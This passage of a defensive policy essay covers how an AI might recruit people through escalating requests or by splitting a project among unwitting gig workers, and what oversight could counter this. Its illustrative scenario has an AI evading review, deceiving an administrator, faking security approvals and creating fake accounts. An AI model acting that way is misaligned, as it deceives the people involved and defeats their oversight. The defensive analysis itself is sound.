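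### Should unwitting workers be liable?

To close the gap, Krook proposes *strict liability* (liability without proof of fault) for both users and hired workers, covering what he calls "common knowledge risks". He argues that strict liability makes people more vigilant, as it does in chemical manufacturing. He also wants new offences for deliberately bypassing an AI's safeguards, and liability for developers whose systems cause serious public harm.

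The argument applies fairly well to users. A user decides to run the agent, benefits from its work and can limit what it spends. Under *vicarious liability*, the law can already hold people responsible for someone else's wrongs because of their formal relationship with that person. Bazargan-Forward gives the example of a commanding officer and her subordinates. A user who gives an agent orders is in a similar position to the officer, whereas a contractor only receives orders.

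A contractor also has few useful precautions. A chemical company can repair a leaking tank, but the proofreader would find nothing wrong with the letter however carefully they read it. Even Malaysia's nuclear specialists could not tell what SCOPE's parts were for. If ignorance were no defence, contractors could be sure of avoiding a crime only by turning down ordinary work.

Strict liability for helpers would also depart from a principle of English law. According to the UK Supreme Court, a person can commit some offences without a guilty mind, but an accessory to those offences must still know the facts that make the act unlawful.

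Prosecutors might use the new law mainly against workers. Krook himself warns that when the user is anonymous, the worker may be the only person the police can identify, which gives them a strong incentive to find a way to hold that person responsible. Someone paid $10 for an errand could then be punished for a crime that an AI planned.

The most practical objection to strict liability is that it would give contractors the same reason as the administrator to stay silent. A contractor who worked out what her errand was for might delete the messages instead of reporting them, and investigators would lose one of the few people who could help them see how the separate tasks fit together.

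Krook's proposal is milder if "common knowledge" really does limit liability. He also expects courts to develop a duty of care for workers, and gives the example of someone who accepts a huge transfer of money from an AI agent without checking where it came from. That is negligence rather than strict liability, because the worker ignored a warning sign most people would have noticed. Under this standard, many money mules would be liable, but the proofreader would not.

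But he describes this as a duty to take reasonable care when dealing with AI agents, and workers often can't tell whether they are dealing with one. RentAHuman's labels, for example, are unreliable. A fairer duty would depend on what the worker could see in the task, such as an unexplained transfer or a request to use someone else's identity.

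## Defences against escalation

Defences against escalation use what the helper knows about the requests. In the idle-servers example, every request goes to the administrator, so by the end of the quarter she knows more than anyone else in the company about what the AI has been asking for.

Sometimes the tasks alone can make a helper suspicious. The German government told members of parliament in the Bundestag's *Einsatz und Gefährdungslage durch sogenannte Wegwerfagenten (Low Level Agenten)* (2026) that social media users can't easily see when a foreign intelligence service is behind an account, but that an average user may well suspect this from the kind of work on offer.

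A complete list of tasks reveals even more. The Jerusalem Post describes how an anonymous contact paid Roy Mizrahi, an Israeli with gambling debts, first to photograph the area around his home and then a car dealership's sales board. He later burned a note attacking the prime minister and moved a buried bag that he believed held a bomb. Finally, he and a friend set out to install a camera facing the road to the defence minister's home, but gave up because there were guards. Mizrahi knew about all of these tasks but took them one at a time. Anyone who saw the whole list would probably have told him to stop well before the camera.

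### Limits set in advance

Each request to the administrator seems only slightly bigger than the last. If she had listed at the start what she would not do, she could compare each request with that list instead.

People who set no limit in advance have to decide once the offer is in front of them. Moti Maman, an Israeli accused of discussing assassinations with Iranian agents, told his interrogators he did not know what he would have done if the agents had brought him a million dollars, according to *Iran's Israeli spy network* (Crissy, 2026).

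Milgram's experiments offer some evidence that people respond to a fixed point in an escalating series. In his later versions, the teacher could hear the learner complain, and at the 150-volt shock the learner first demanded to be let go. Packer (2008), in *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, pooled eight experiments and found that refusals were most likely at 150 volts in all of them. Experiments with less obedience overall had more refusals at 150 volts, but not at any other level. Refusals did not increase as the learner expressed more pain.

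Packer suggests that the people who refused thought the learner's right to leave outweighed the experimenter's orders. They tended to stop when the learner had withdrawn his consent, which made the next shock a different kind of act. They were less likely to stop when the next shock was only somewhat worse than the last.

If that is right, a limit should name a kind of act. A rule such as "I will not sign a statement I know to be false" would protect the administrator better than a cap on the number of machines, because the AI can approach a cap in small steps and then ask for one more machine.

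None of Milgram's teachers had set a limit beforehand, so this is only indirect evidence. In the closest condition, the learner set the limit, saying at the outset that he would take part only if he could leave when he wanted. In that condition, 16 of 40 teachers went to 450 volts, compared with 25 of 40 in the corresponding condition where he didn't say this. The effect of his statement was not statistically significant when Haslam and colleagues analysed the conditions together.

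A helper can set a limit and still agree to harmful requests. Stern refused to commit murder or arson, according to investigators, but still delivered threats. The administrator needs a limit that stops her before she has something to hide, but one that low will also catch honest requests, since companies sometimes need to reserve machines for maintenance. Reaching the limit could therefore require her to ask a colleague rather than refuse.

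### A colleague who says no

Seeing someone else refuse can make it much easier to refuse. In another of Milgram's conditions, two accomplices posed as fellow teachers and defied the experimenter, who urged the participant to continue. Only 4 of 40 participants went to 450 volts, compared with the usual 25. Two accomplices who urged the participant on raised the usual number by only four.

Disagreement between people in charge also seems to matter. When one experimenter said to stop and another said to continue, 4 of 20 participants went to the top of the scale.

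Jerry Burger's partial replication in 2009, which went only as far as 150 volts, included a condition in which an accomplice refused to go on. Miller, in *Reflections on “Replicating Milgram” (Burger, 2009)*, notes that this did not significantly reduce obedience. One rebel may be less persuasive than the two in Milgram's experiment, and Burger's participants had less time to change their minds. Haslam and colleagues also point out that, in tape recordings, Milgram's experimenter often went beyond the four set replies, so the pressure on participants may have varied between his conditions. A dissenter probably helps, but perhaps not as much as Milgram's result of 4 out of 40 suggests.

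A dissenter who is also being paid may be less persuasive. For example, one young Israeli's warning about Iranian espionage allegedly led only to a suggestion to ask for more money.

The administrator deals with the AI alone, so she won't hear objections unless the company arranges for someone else to see the requests. The company could copy a colleague from another team into every request for an exception to the rules. A second AI system could also check the requests, but if it ran on the same model, it might share the first system's goal or miss the same problems.

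### A reviewer who sees every request

A reviewer who looks only at the latest request can make the same mistake as the administrator. Suppose the company rejects any request that is more than 50% bigger than the one before. An AI that asks for a third more each time will always pass, and after eight increases its request will be about ten times the size of the first. If the company instead rejects any request more than 50% bigger than the first one, it will stop the AI at the second increase, which is 78% above the first request.

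It also helps if the reviewer has no history with the requester, because they then have no earlier approval to defend. Staw's students who took over someone else's failing investment were in the same position. The woman in Eilat who recognised a military base and refused to film it had also done no earlier jobs for the handler.

This evidence is thin, because neither Staw's students nor the woman in Eilat was reviewing a series of requests. But even a mediocre reviewer could make a large difference. In the illustrative model, the administrator's five requests have about a 77% chance of staying hidden. If the company adds three monthly reviews, each with a 30% chance of spotting the pattern, that chance falls to about 27%. The 30% is invented, and reviews by one person would not really be independent, since she may miss in the third month what she missed in the first.

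The reviewer needs a record that the AI did not write, because an AI that summarised its own requests could leave out the suspicious ones. It could also spread its requests across chat, email and the ticketing system so that no single log contained them all. The company would have to collect the messages from each system itself.

Reviewers can also get used to an AI's requests, as the administrator did. Someone who has passed the reserved machines in two monthly reviews is already starting to see them as normal, so the company should change the reviewer from time to time. It should also keep the list of items to review short. A reviewer who has to read every routine job extension will soon stop reading closely, but permanent exceptions and requests without a stated reason are probably few enough to check properly.

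### Rotation and mandatory leave

Banks have long used job rotation and mandatory leave to catch fraud by staff. US bank regulators have recommended since the 1990s that people in sensitive posts spend two consecutive weeks away from work each year while someone else does their job. A clerk who hides a theft by adjusting the accounts every few days can't adjust them while she is away, and her replacement may notice that the figures don't match.

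The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveys its members about their cases and has found smaller losses in organisations that use these methods. However, the surveys cover only discovered frauds, and organisations that rotate their staff may have better controls in general. There seems to be no test of either method against escalating requests.

Rotating administrators should in theory work well against escalation, because a new administrator hasn't agreed to any earlier requests and has no habit of saying yes to this AI. Replacing the requester is less certain to help, because the foot-in-the-door effect persisted in the yard-sign experiment even when a different person made the second request.

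But the new administrator inherits the results of the earlier favours. She finds a job with a permanent extension and a block of machines marked for maintenance, and may assume things have always been this way. The AI could then continue escalating its requests from that point. To prevent this, the company could cancel every exception at the handover unless someone can explain why it is still needed.

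Two weeks' leave is a weaker interruption, because an AI can wait until the administrator comes back. Her absence may not reveal anything either, since the reserved machines don't need her daily attention. Leave is more useful if it covers the end of the quarter, because her deputy then has to sign the capacity report, and the AI must ask someone with no history of favours to sign a false statement.

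Rotation has a cost too, since each person sees a shorter stretch of the requests, which could help an AI that divides its work.

### What the warning campaigns have measured

Germany, Israel and Ukraine have run public campaigns against the kind of recruitment that Russia and Iran use. The authorities have published many figures on reports, arrests and publicity, but none that show whether a campaign made people less likely to accept a task.

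Germany's federal police office (BKA) and the country's three intelligence services began a campaign called "Don't become a disposable agent!" on 2 September 2025. It aims to persuade social media users to ignore recruiters and report them (BKA, 2025). When members of parliament asked in May 2026 how effective the campaign had been, the government answered that it had attracted public attention and had therefore achieved its goal. The government gave no figures for how many people had reported an approach or turned one down. It also mentioned an increase in leads about Russian spying and sabotage, but that could reflect more reporting, more Russian activity or both.

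Israel's campaign, "Easy money, heavy price", started in July 2025 on radio, websites and social media. Cyprus Mail's *National advertising blitz urges Israelis not to spy for Iran* (2025) describes two 20-second videos, one of a father eating with his family and one of a man drinking with friends. The Jerusalem Post reports that the campaign also warns people that they could face up to 15 years in prison.

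Israeli authorities had found more than 25 cases in the year before the campaign, and new ones kept appearing afterwards. The campaign's effect is unclear, because officials already expected Iran to step up its recruiting, and nobody knows how many more Israelis would have accepted offers without the warnings. Some people were already refusing before the campaign. Maor Goren, a senior police officer, said that for every Israeli who accepted an offer, others broke off contact and told the police, though he did not say how many.

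The threat of prison may also seem remote, because potential recruits have seen few of the sentences that Shalev looked for.

Ukraine has published the most figures. At the end of 2024 the Security Service of Ukraine (SSU) launched a Telegram chatbot called "Burn the FSB-man", after Russia's security service, the FSB. People can use it to report which app a recruiter used, what he wanted them to attack, and his phone number or nickname (SSU, *Burn the FSB-man*). The chatbot had received more than 5,000 reports by April 2025 and more than 18,000 by February 2026, according to LB.ua's *The SBU chat-bot on recruitment attempts has already received over 18,000 reports* (2026). That is roughly 1,300 reports a month between the two dates. The rate in the first few months was probably similar, so the rising total does not show that people are using the chatbot more.

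It also doesn't show how many reports were useful. Russia's FSB runs its own hotline, and according to agency figures in The Moscow Times' *Russia’s FSB Says Tip-Offs Climbed to Almost 150K in 2025* (2026), almost 16,000 of about 147,000 calls, or about 11%, contained significant information. The Ukrainian share could be much higher or lower.

Some claims about the chatbot's success cannot be right. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “Bust FSB agent” chatbot receives 5,000 reports of Russian recruitment attempts* (2025) credits it with helping the authorities detain more than 600 people over 18 months, but the chatbot had existed for only about five months. For 2026, SSU's *The FSB will become anyone to make you a traitor* counts 84 acts of sabotage and terrorism that the authorities prevented, but does not attribute any of them to the campaign.

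The best evidence that the campaign has an effect is a handful of individual cases. A few days after officers gave a talk at a school in the Ternopil region, a pupil told the police that someone was trying to recruit her. Olena Semykina, an SSU adviser, told LB.ua that the report prevented a crime and identified the handler. The SSU has also honoured four teenagers who reported recruiters, one of whom had refused to carry out an attack despite pressure. These reports may well have saved lives, but the teenagers might have made them without the campaign.

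Recruitment has continued. InternetUA's *Спецслужби Росії завербували 365 неповнолітніх українців* (2026) reports that Russia recruited 365 Ukrainian minors between 2024 and 2026, about a quarter of all its recruits. The figure is a total for all three years, so it doesn't show whether recruitment fell after the campaign began.

A better test is possible because the authorities held their talks at only some schools and universities in each region. They could compare how often students reported recruiters, and how often students were later caught working for one, between places that had a talk and places that did not. There is no sign that they have done so.

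Recruiters can also exploit people's willingness to help the authorities. In 2026 Russian operatives posed as police and officers of the Security Service of Ukraine (SSU), which says it uncovered dozens of such attempts. One retired soldier still believed he had been working for his own country even when officers detained him. An AI could similarly send the administrator a message that appears to come from the company's security team and approves the AI's request.

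### A way out for people already involved

A warning about prison may stop someone from accepting a first task, but it can also give someone who has already done three tasks another reason to stay silent. Recruiters exploit this fear. Ukrainian prosecutors list money, blackmail and threats as the main reasons minors get involved. A promise of leniency would make such threats less effective.

Some laws already offer leniency to people who come forward. Germany's criminal code has long allowed courts to reduce or waive the punishment of an agent who voluntarily stops and tells the authorities what they know. Ukraine's exempts a citizen from punishment for treason if they report their contact with a foreign state before carrying out any of its instructions. But the announcement of the German campaign mentions prison sentences of up to ten years and not leniency. The SSU promises confidentiality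 to people who use its chatbot, which is useful to someone afraid of their handler but does not guarantee leniency.

A helper who thinks she is unlikely to be caught needs more leniency to come forward. Suppose the administrator has signed the false report and believes there is a 20% chance that the company will find out and dismiss her. If dismissal counts as a penalty of 100, staying silent carries an expected penalty of 20. Halving the penalty for people who come forward would still leave her facing 50, so she would be better off saying nothing. Reporting becomes the safer choice only if its penalty is below 20, which might mean a formal warning. The calculation leaves out her conscience and the strain of keeping a secret, both of which favour reporting.

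Harsher penalties do not encourage recruits to come forward if they apply equally to people who confess. In April 2026 Germany raised its normal sentence for working as a foreign agent from a fine or up to five years in prison to between six months and ten years in prison. The change may deter new recruits, but it could also make existing ones more reluctant to come forward.

Many competition authorities offer leniency by waiving the fine for the first company that confesses to a cartel, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. The administrator has no human partner who might confess before her. To get her to come forward, her company would have to rely on generous leniency or on a real chance that a reviewer will find the false report.

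A very generous offer could tempt people to take a requester's money for a while before reporting the requests. This is less of a concern with the administrator, because nobody is paying her for the favours. The company could also give full protection to anyone who reports before signing something false, and only partial protection after that. She would then have a strong reason to speak up after the fourth request, when she has broken a rule but has not yet lied.

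An administrator also needs a way to report a suspicious request to a person. If the AI sorts the company's email or answers its helpdesk, her report might go straight to the AI that made the request. Ukrainian officers who visit schools hand out flyers with their own phone numbers, so that pupils can call at any hour and reach someone they have met. A company could similarly give its administrators the phone number of someone they know.

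## Defences against compartmentalization

Each of the dozen contractors in the idle-servers example can report only one errand. Warning them about suspicious requests would achieve little, because no single request looks suspicious. To expose the project, somebody has to see several of the errands and have a reason to compare them.

### Who could connect the fragments

| Who | What they can see | What they usually can't see |
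|---|---|---|
| Gig platform | Every task on its own site, and which account posted it | Tasks on other sites, and what happens to the results |
| Payment company | Who pays whom, how much and how often | What the work was |
| Employer or staffing agency | The client's name and everything the client ordered from it | What the client bought elsewhere |
| Company running the AI | The AI's messages, plans and purchases, if it keeps logs | Anything the AI does through accounts the company doesn't know about |
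| Organisation at the end of the chain | The finished result, such as a new customer's booking | How many strangers helped to produce it |
| Contractor | One task and the name the requester gave | All the other tasks |

A gig platform can link tasks that workers see as unrelated. On RentAHuman, Mehta and Deshkumar found one account that had posted under three names visible to workers but kept the same identifier. They also found 55 groups of listings with nearly identical titles, which can suggest a common requester even when the accounts differ.

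But tracing several tasks to one requester doesn't show that they are harmful. If a platform linked the errands in the idle-servers example, it would see someone registering a business name, renting a mailbox and ordering a logo, as anyone starting an honest small business might. The errands look suspicious only to someone who knows that the business has no staff or trade and is about to book a large block of idle machines.

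The person who handles that booking is therefore in a better position than the platform, because she has one new customer to check rather than thousands of errands, and she can do it before the AI gets the machines. She should use information that the customer did not supply, because an AI that can invent a company can also invent its references.

### How banks add up cash

US banks have had to link transactions in this way for decades. They must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and some customers avoided the reports by splitting a large sum into smaller ones. In 1987 the Treasury responded by requiring banks to add related transactions together, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by Congress's watchdog agency.

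Under the US federal rule *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* (eCFR), a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are "by or on behalf of any person" and total more than $10,000 in or out in one business day. Transactions at all its US branches count together. If three people each deposit $4,000 in cash for the same customer at different branches on the same day, and the bank knows this, it must report $12,000 because all three deposits were made on behalf of one person.

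A separate law makes the splitting itself a crime. govinfo's *§ 5324. Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* sets a maximum sentence of five years, or ten in aggravated cases, for structuring transactions to evade the reports or helping to do so. It applies whether the person uses one bank or several, and its text does not require the money to come from crime. But the person must act for the purpose of evading a report, so a courier unaware of that purpose commits no offence under it.

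A similar rule could require gig platforms to treat all the tasks posted on behalf of one requester as a single project, and to review the project once it reached a certain size. That size would be hard to measure, because setting up a mailbox and designing a logo can't be added together the way three deposits of $4,000 add up to $12,000. A platform could count workers or look for unusual combinations of tasks, but neither has an obvious threshold.

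Banning the splitting of work would be harder still, because nearly every business divides its work, whereas few people have an honest reason to break up a deposit so that the bank won't report it. A ban would have to apply only to people who divide work to hide a crime, and an AI that did so could not go to prison. The cash-reporting rule also covers a single day at a single bank, while an AI's tasks might take weeks and involve several platforms.

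Even for cash, the system produces far more reports than anyone reads. Financial institutions filed about 167 million of them between 2014 and 2023, and law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% through the main government portal. Some institutions told GAO that the rules for adding up transactions were unclear, and some agencies said that large combined reports about unrelated people were no use to them. The $10,000 threshold dates from 1972, and GAO calculated that adjusting it for inflation, to about $73,000, would have cut the number of reports by at least 90%.

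Unread reports can still become useful later. CPA Practice Advisor's *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations* says that the main suspect had a cash report on file in nearly 67% of the US tax authority's criminal investigations in the 2025 financial year. Only 11.7% of investigations began with a filing of any kind under the law that requires these reports. Having a report on file doesn't show that it helped, since people who handle a lot of cash tend to have one. Still, the figures suggest that such records are more useful for following up a suspicion than for raising one.

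Gig platforms could use their records in the same way. In the illustrative model of forty contractors, the chance of staying hidden falls from 92% to 67%, before any linking, if an investigator can trace the requester from every report instead of one in five. The platform would only have to keep its records and search them when a contractor complained, not spot the project by itself.

### The screening test on RentAHuman

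Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple screening rules on their 303 RentAHuman listings. The rules covered signs such as requests to open accounts, shared passwords, contact outside the platform, and low pay with a large number of places. Together they flagged 52 listings, 51 of which the researchers labelled abusive.

That result probably overstates how well the rules would do on new listings. The researchers labelled the listings first, then wrote the rules and tested them on the same listings. This order let them fit the rules to abuse they had already found, though they regard it as a safeguard because the rules could not influence the labels. The rules did affect two labels, because the researchers rechecked two borderline listings that the rules had flagged and then counted them as abuse. They also left obvious tests and spam out of the count of false alarms.

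Even a perfect score would be weak evidence that the rules can stop compartmentalization, because they catch tasks that look bad on their own. Anyone would find a request for 100 email accounts with a shared password suspicious, but a request to proofread a business letter looks ordinary, and a rule that flagged it would have to flag every other proofreading job too. Even the listings for calls to a public library had a visible oddity that most fragments would lack, because they told workers to send their answers to an outside program.

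### False alarms in a million tasks

Abuse was also unusually common in the RentAHuman sample, at about one listing in six, so a rule that flags listings there has a good chance of being right. On a large platform where very few tasks are harmful, the same rule would mostly flag legitimate listings.

Suppose a platform handles a million tasks, of which 100 are harmful. A screen that catches 95% of the harmful tasks and wrongly flags 1% of the others will produce 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is true. At five minutes per alarm, one full-time reviewer would need about five months to check them all.

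| Screen applied to the million tasks | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 95 | About 10,000 |
| Catches 95%, with the false-alarm rate from the RentAHuman test (0.4%) | 95 | About 4,000 |
| Catches 95% and wrongly flags 1%, then a second, independent check of the same quality | 90 | About 100 |
| Cannot tell harmful tasks from honest ones, flags 1% of everything | 1 | About 10,000 |

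The last row most closely resembles compartmentalization. If a fragment looks exactly like an honest task, a screen that checks each task separately will flag both at the same rate. A stricter screen catches more fragments only by also flagging more honest work.

A second check helps a great deal, but only if it uses different evidence from the first, because a check that reads the same text will probably make the same mistakes. For example, the first check could read the task while the second looks at who is paying for it and what else they have ordered. Linking tasks is useful for the second check.

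Linking tasks also allows weak signs of harm to be combined. Suppose requesters refuse to say what their firm does twice as often in harmful tasks as in honest ones. On a single task, a refusal would raise the chance of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, which is too small to act on. If ten linked tasks each had a different sign of that strength, and the signs were independent, the chance would rise to nearly 1 in 10. That would justify phoning the requester, but not accusing them. In practice the signs would often have a common cause, because a firm that is secretive for honest reasons will probably be secretive in all ten tasks.

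### Verified requesters and stated purposes

A platform could require every requester to prove who they are. This would help link requests, since one verified person could not easily pass as ten clients. It would also give investigators someone to contact.

But verifying a requester's identity doesn't reveal their purpose. In the Malaysian centrifuge factory case, SCOPE knew that its order came from Tahir, a real businessman with connections to its parent company. The person using a verified account may also have borrowed or bought it from someone else, and some RentAHuman listings offered to pay people to open accounts. The platform's "certified" badge appeared on several listings that Mehta and Deshkumar considered abusive, so a careless check may be worse than none if workers rely on it.

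Verifying a piece of software is harder than verifying a person. Zhu and Cai point out that the protocols that connect AI agents to tools and to each other help them work together but do not establish trustworthy delegation. A platform may know which agent posted a task but not whether the agent's user wanted it.

Platforms could also require requesters to state what each task is for. An AI can write a plausible purpose in seconds, so one statement is weak evidence by itself. SCOPE's staff also had a stated purpose, which was a cover story about oil and gas. Comparing statements is more useful. If a requester tells the proofreader that the company sells furniture and the logo designer that it analyses medical data, a platform that keeps both answers can detect a contradiction that neither worker could see. The AI could avoid this by telling everyone the same story, but that story would have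 to fit every task.

Some workers, like the one who walked in circles in Porto, may not care what the task is for. A platform might do better to ask clients for a purpose only when an ordinary job involves someone else's identity, a delivery, or access to a building or account. Honest clients would then explain themselves less often, and reviewers would have fewer statements to read.

### Telling workers that the requester is an AI

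Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required developers to design AI systems so that people know when they are dealing with one. The European Commission (2026) says in its guidelines that this duty covers agents that make bookings, handle correspondence or negotiate contracts. Such an agent must disclose that it is an AI and name the person it is acting for.

An agent must also answer honestly if someone asks whether it is a machine, according to *Show your work* (2026), a summary of the guidelines by the law firm DLA Piper. This would forbid answers like GPT-4's excuse to the TaskRabbit worker. Calling the system an "assistant" is not enough disclosure. There is an exception when a reasonably observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI, but the Commission interprets it narrowly. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle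 what the law means. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

A contractor learns nothing about the project from knowing that the requester is an AI. It would hardly surprise anyone on RentAHuman, where people sign up expecting to work for AI agents. Contractors could learn much more from the name of whoever is behind the agent. In the idle-servers example, an honest agent would have to tell every contractor that it was acting for the company that owns the servers. The contractor who fills in the customer form might then wonder why that company was creating a customer for itself.

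A misaligned AI might not be honest. A model that creates fake accounts, as Claude Mythos 5 did, could also leave out a disclosure or give a false name. When a developer can't predict whether an agent will deal with people, the European Commission wants disclosure built into the agent's architecture. If the software around the model adds the notice to every message, the model has less opportunity to leave it out.

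The duty also leaves gaps on gig platforms. It applies to the developer of the AI system, and a website that only passes on AI-generated content from others is not responsible for that content under the Act. If a person copies an AI's task description onto the site, the duty might not apply, because the worker may be dealing with that person and not directly with the AI.

A platform can close part of this gap by itself, because it records whether a task came through its website or a software channel. Mehta and Deshkumar propose showing workers this information, which would not depend on the requester's honesty. This measure would still miss agents that use the website through a browser and people who post an AI's requests by hand.

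The AI Act also requires developers to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, and since 2 December 2026 this has applied to systems that were already on the market. A platform could check its listings for these marks. But DLA Piper warns that a missing mark does not prove that a person wrote the text, because ordinary processing can remove the mark. A mark also does not show whether the text is true.

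### Workers comparing notes

Workers could do some of the linking themselves. People who do small jobs on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform review requesters on Turkopticon, a site that Lilly Irani and Six Silberman described in a 2013 paper. The workers rate how well requesters communicate, how generously and promptly they pay, and how fairly they judge the work.

These ratings protect workers from bad clients, but an AI that paid on time and answered politely would get excellent reviews, whatever it did with the results. To expose a divided project, workers would also have to describe their tasks. The proofreader and the contractor who registered the business both know the fictitious company's name, so if they included it in their reviews, either could find the other by searching for it.

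The chance of this depends heavily on how many workers take part. If each of the dozen contractors has a 10% chance of posting about the job, the chance that at least two of them do is about 34%. If each has a 20% chance, that rises to about 73%. With forty contractors and a 10% chance each, it is 92%. These are only the chances that two descriptions exist, and somebody would still have to notice that they belong together.

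Workers have good reasons not to post publicly about their tasks. A contractor who earned $10 has little to gain from writing about the job, and the client may have asked for confidentiality. Honest companies would also object if strangers published their plans. A private channel to the platform would avoid some of these problems, but workers would depend on the platform to compare the reports, and they may not trust it to act against a paying client.

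### Someone responsible for the whole

Access to the fragments isn't enough if everybody assumes that comparing them is someone else's job. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (*Aligning AI Teams*, 2026) found this problem in teams of AI agents. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The researchers designed the task so that no solution could do both, to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

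In some runs a single agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models in the study, the share of sepsis cases the software caught was about 59 percentage points lower when a team built it than when a single agent did. For two less capable models, the gap was only one to five points.

Nobody had hidden the purpose from these agents, but they tended to stay within their own part of the work. The teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete system, notice the harm or try to fix it. Across all the models, the single agents' software caught about 24 percentage points more cases than the teams' software did. The difference fell to about 4 points when the researchers accounted for those three behaviours.

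Telling every agent that it was responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help either, even when they were told to consider the whole system. A group chat, the nearest equivalent to workers comparing notes, helped somewhat with two of the models. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the system, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written statement of what the finished system had to achieve.

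Srinivasan and colleagues did not test any of this on people, and all the agents ran on models from one company. In another task, recommending news articles, the combined remedy again did best, but the agents' failure to take responsibility explained less of the gap. The agents could also open any file the team had produced, but the proofreader can't see anyone else's errand, so making her the safety lead would achieve nothing.

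For hired strangers, the equivalent would be someone at the platform, or at the company running the AI, who can see all of a requester's tasks, has the job of asking what they would accomplish together, and has the authority to stop them. The results for the agents give some reason to prefer this to a general appeal for vigilance, which resembles telling everyone that they are responsible.

### When the two sets of defences conflict

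Some defences against escalation make compartmentalization easier. With rotation, for example, each administrator sees only a few months of the AI's requests. Strict need-to-know rules limit how much an AI can get from one person, but they also stop her from seeing how her part fits with the others. A long working relationship has the opposite effect. A bookkeeper who has dealt with a client for ten years will notice a strange payment, but she may also be more willing to let it pass.

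The 9/11 Commission criticised need-to-know rules for keeping investigators from combining what they knew. In July 2001, an FBI agent in Phoenix warned in a memo that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. The following month, agents in Minneapolis who had not seen the memo arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student who had made his instructors suspicious. The Commission did not think that sharing the memo would have uncovered the plot, but thought it might have led the FBI to take Moussaoui more seriously. In its 2004 report, it called for a "need-to-share" culture, arguing that need-to-know rules depend on someone knowing in advance who will need a piece of information.

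Wider sharing also increases the harm one person can do. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, copied about 250,000 diplomatic cables from a network that many people could access. An AI that won over someone with such access would also get far more from them than from someone who knew only their own job.

Banking regulators face a similar choice. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the US Treasury is considering basing reporting thresholds partly on how long a bank has had a customer. This could reduce false alarms, because a bank knows what is normal for a long-standing customer. It could also help anyone patient enough to build up trust before asking for something harmful.

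A company can reduce the conflict by rotating staff while keeping the records in one place. A new administrator could then read everything the AI had asked her predecessors for, if she has time and the AI did not write the records.

A company that can't adopt every defence should choose which to put in place first based on the kind of work involved. No study has compared these options, so the order below is a judgement based on where each strategy is weakest.

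| Kind of work | Example | First defence |
|---|---|---|
| One person controls something that few others can | Releasing servers, approving large payments | An outside reviewer who sees every unusual request, followed by rotation |
| Many strangers do small, ordinary tasks | Proofreading, drawing logos, collecting post | Records that connect every task to a verified payer, and someone responsible for searching them |
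| Separate tasks lead to one approval or delivery | Accepting a new customer, taking in an unexpected parcel | A careful check at that last step |
| The work has to stay secret | Weapons research, computer security | A few people who can see all of it and stop it |

The company in the idle-servers example should probably start with the booking desk and a reviewer for the administrator. Both are inside the company, and neither requires it to monitor huge numbers of errands on someone else's website. A gig platform has no booking desk, so it would have to start with its records.

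Compartmentalization is hardest to defend against when the work is secret. At Oak Ridge, only visitors who could cross the Army's boundaries, Segrè and Feynman, found the danger. But people with such wide access are also the ones whose help would be most useful to an AI, and they are hard to rotate because few others know enough to replace them. They need a reviewer as much as the administrator does, and that reviewer has to learn some of the secrets too.
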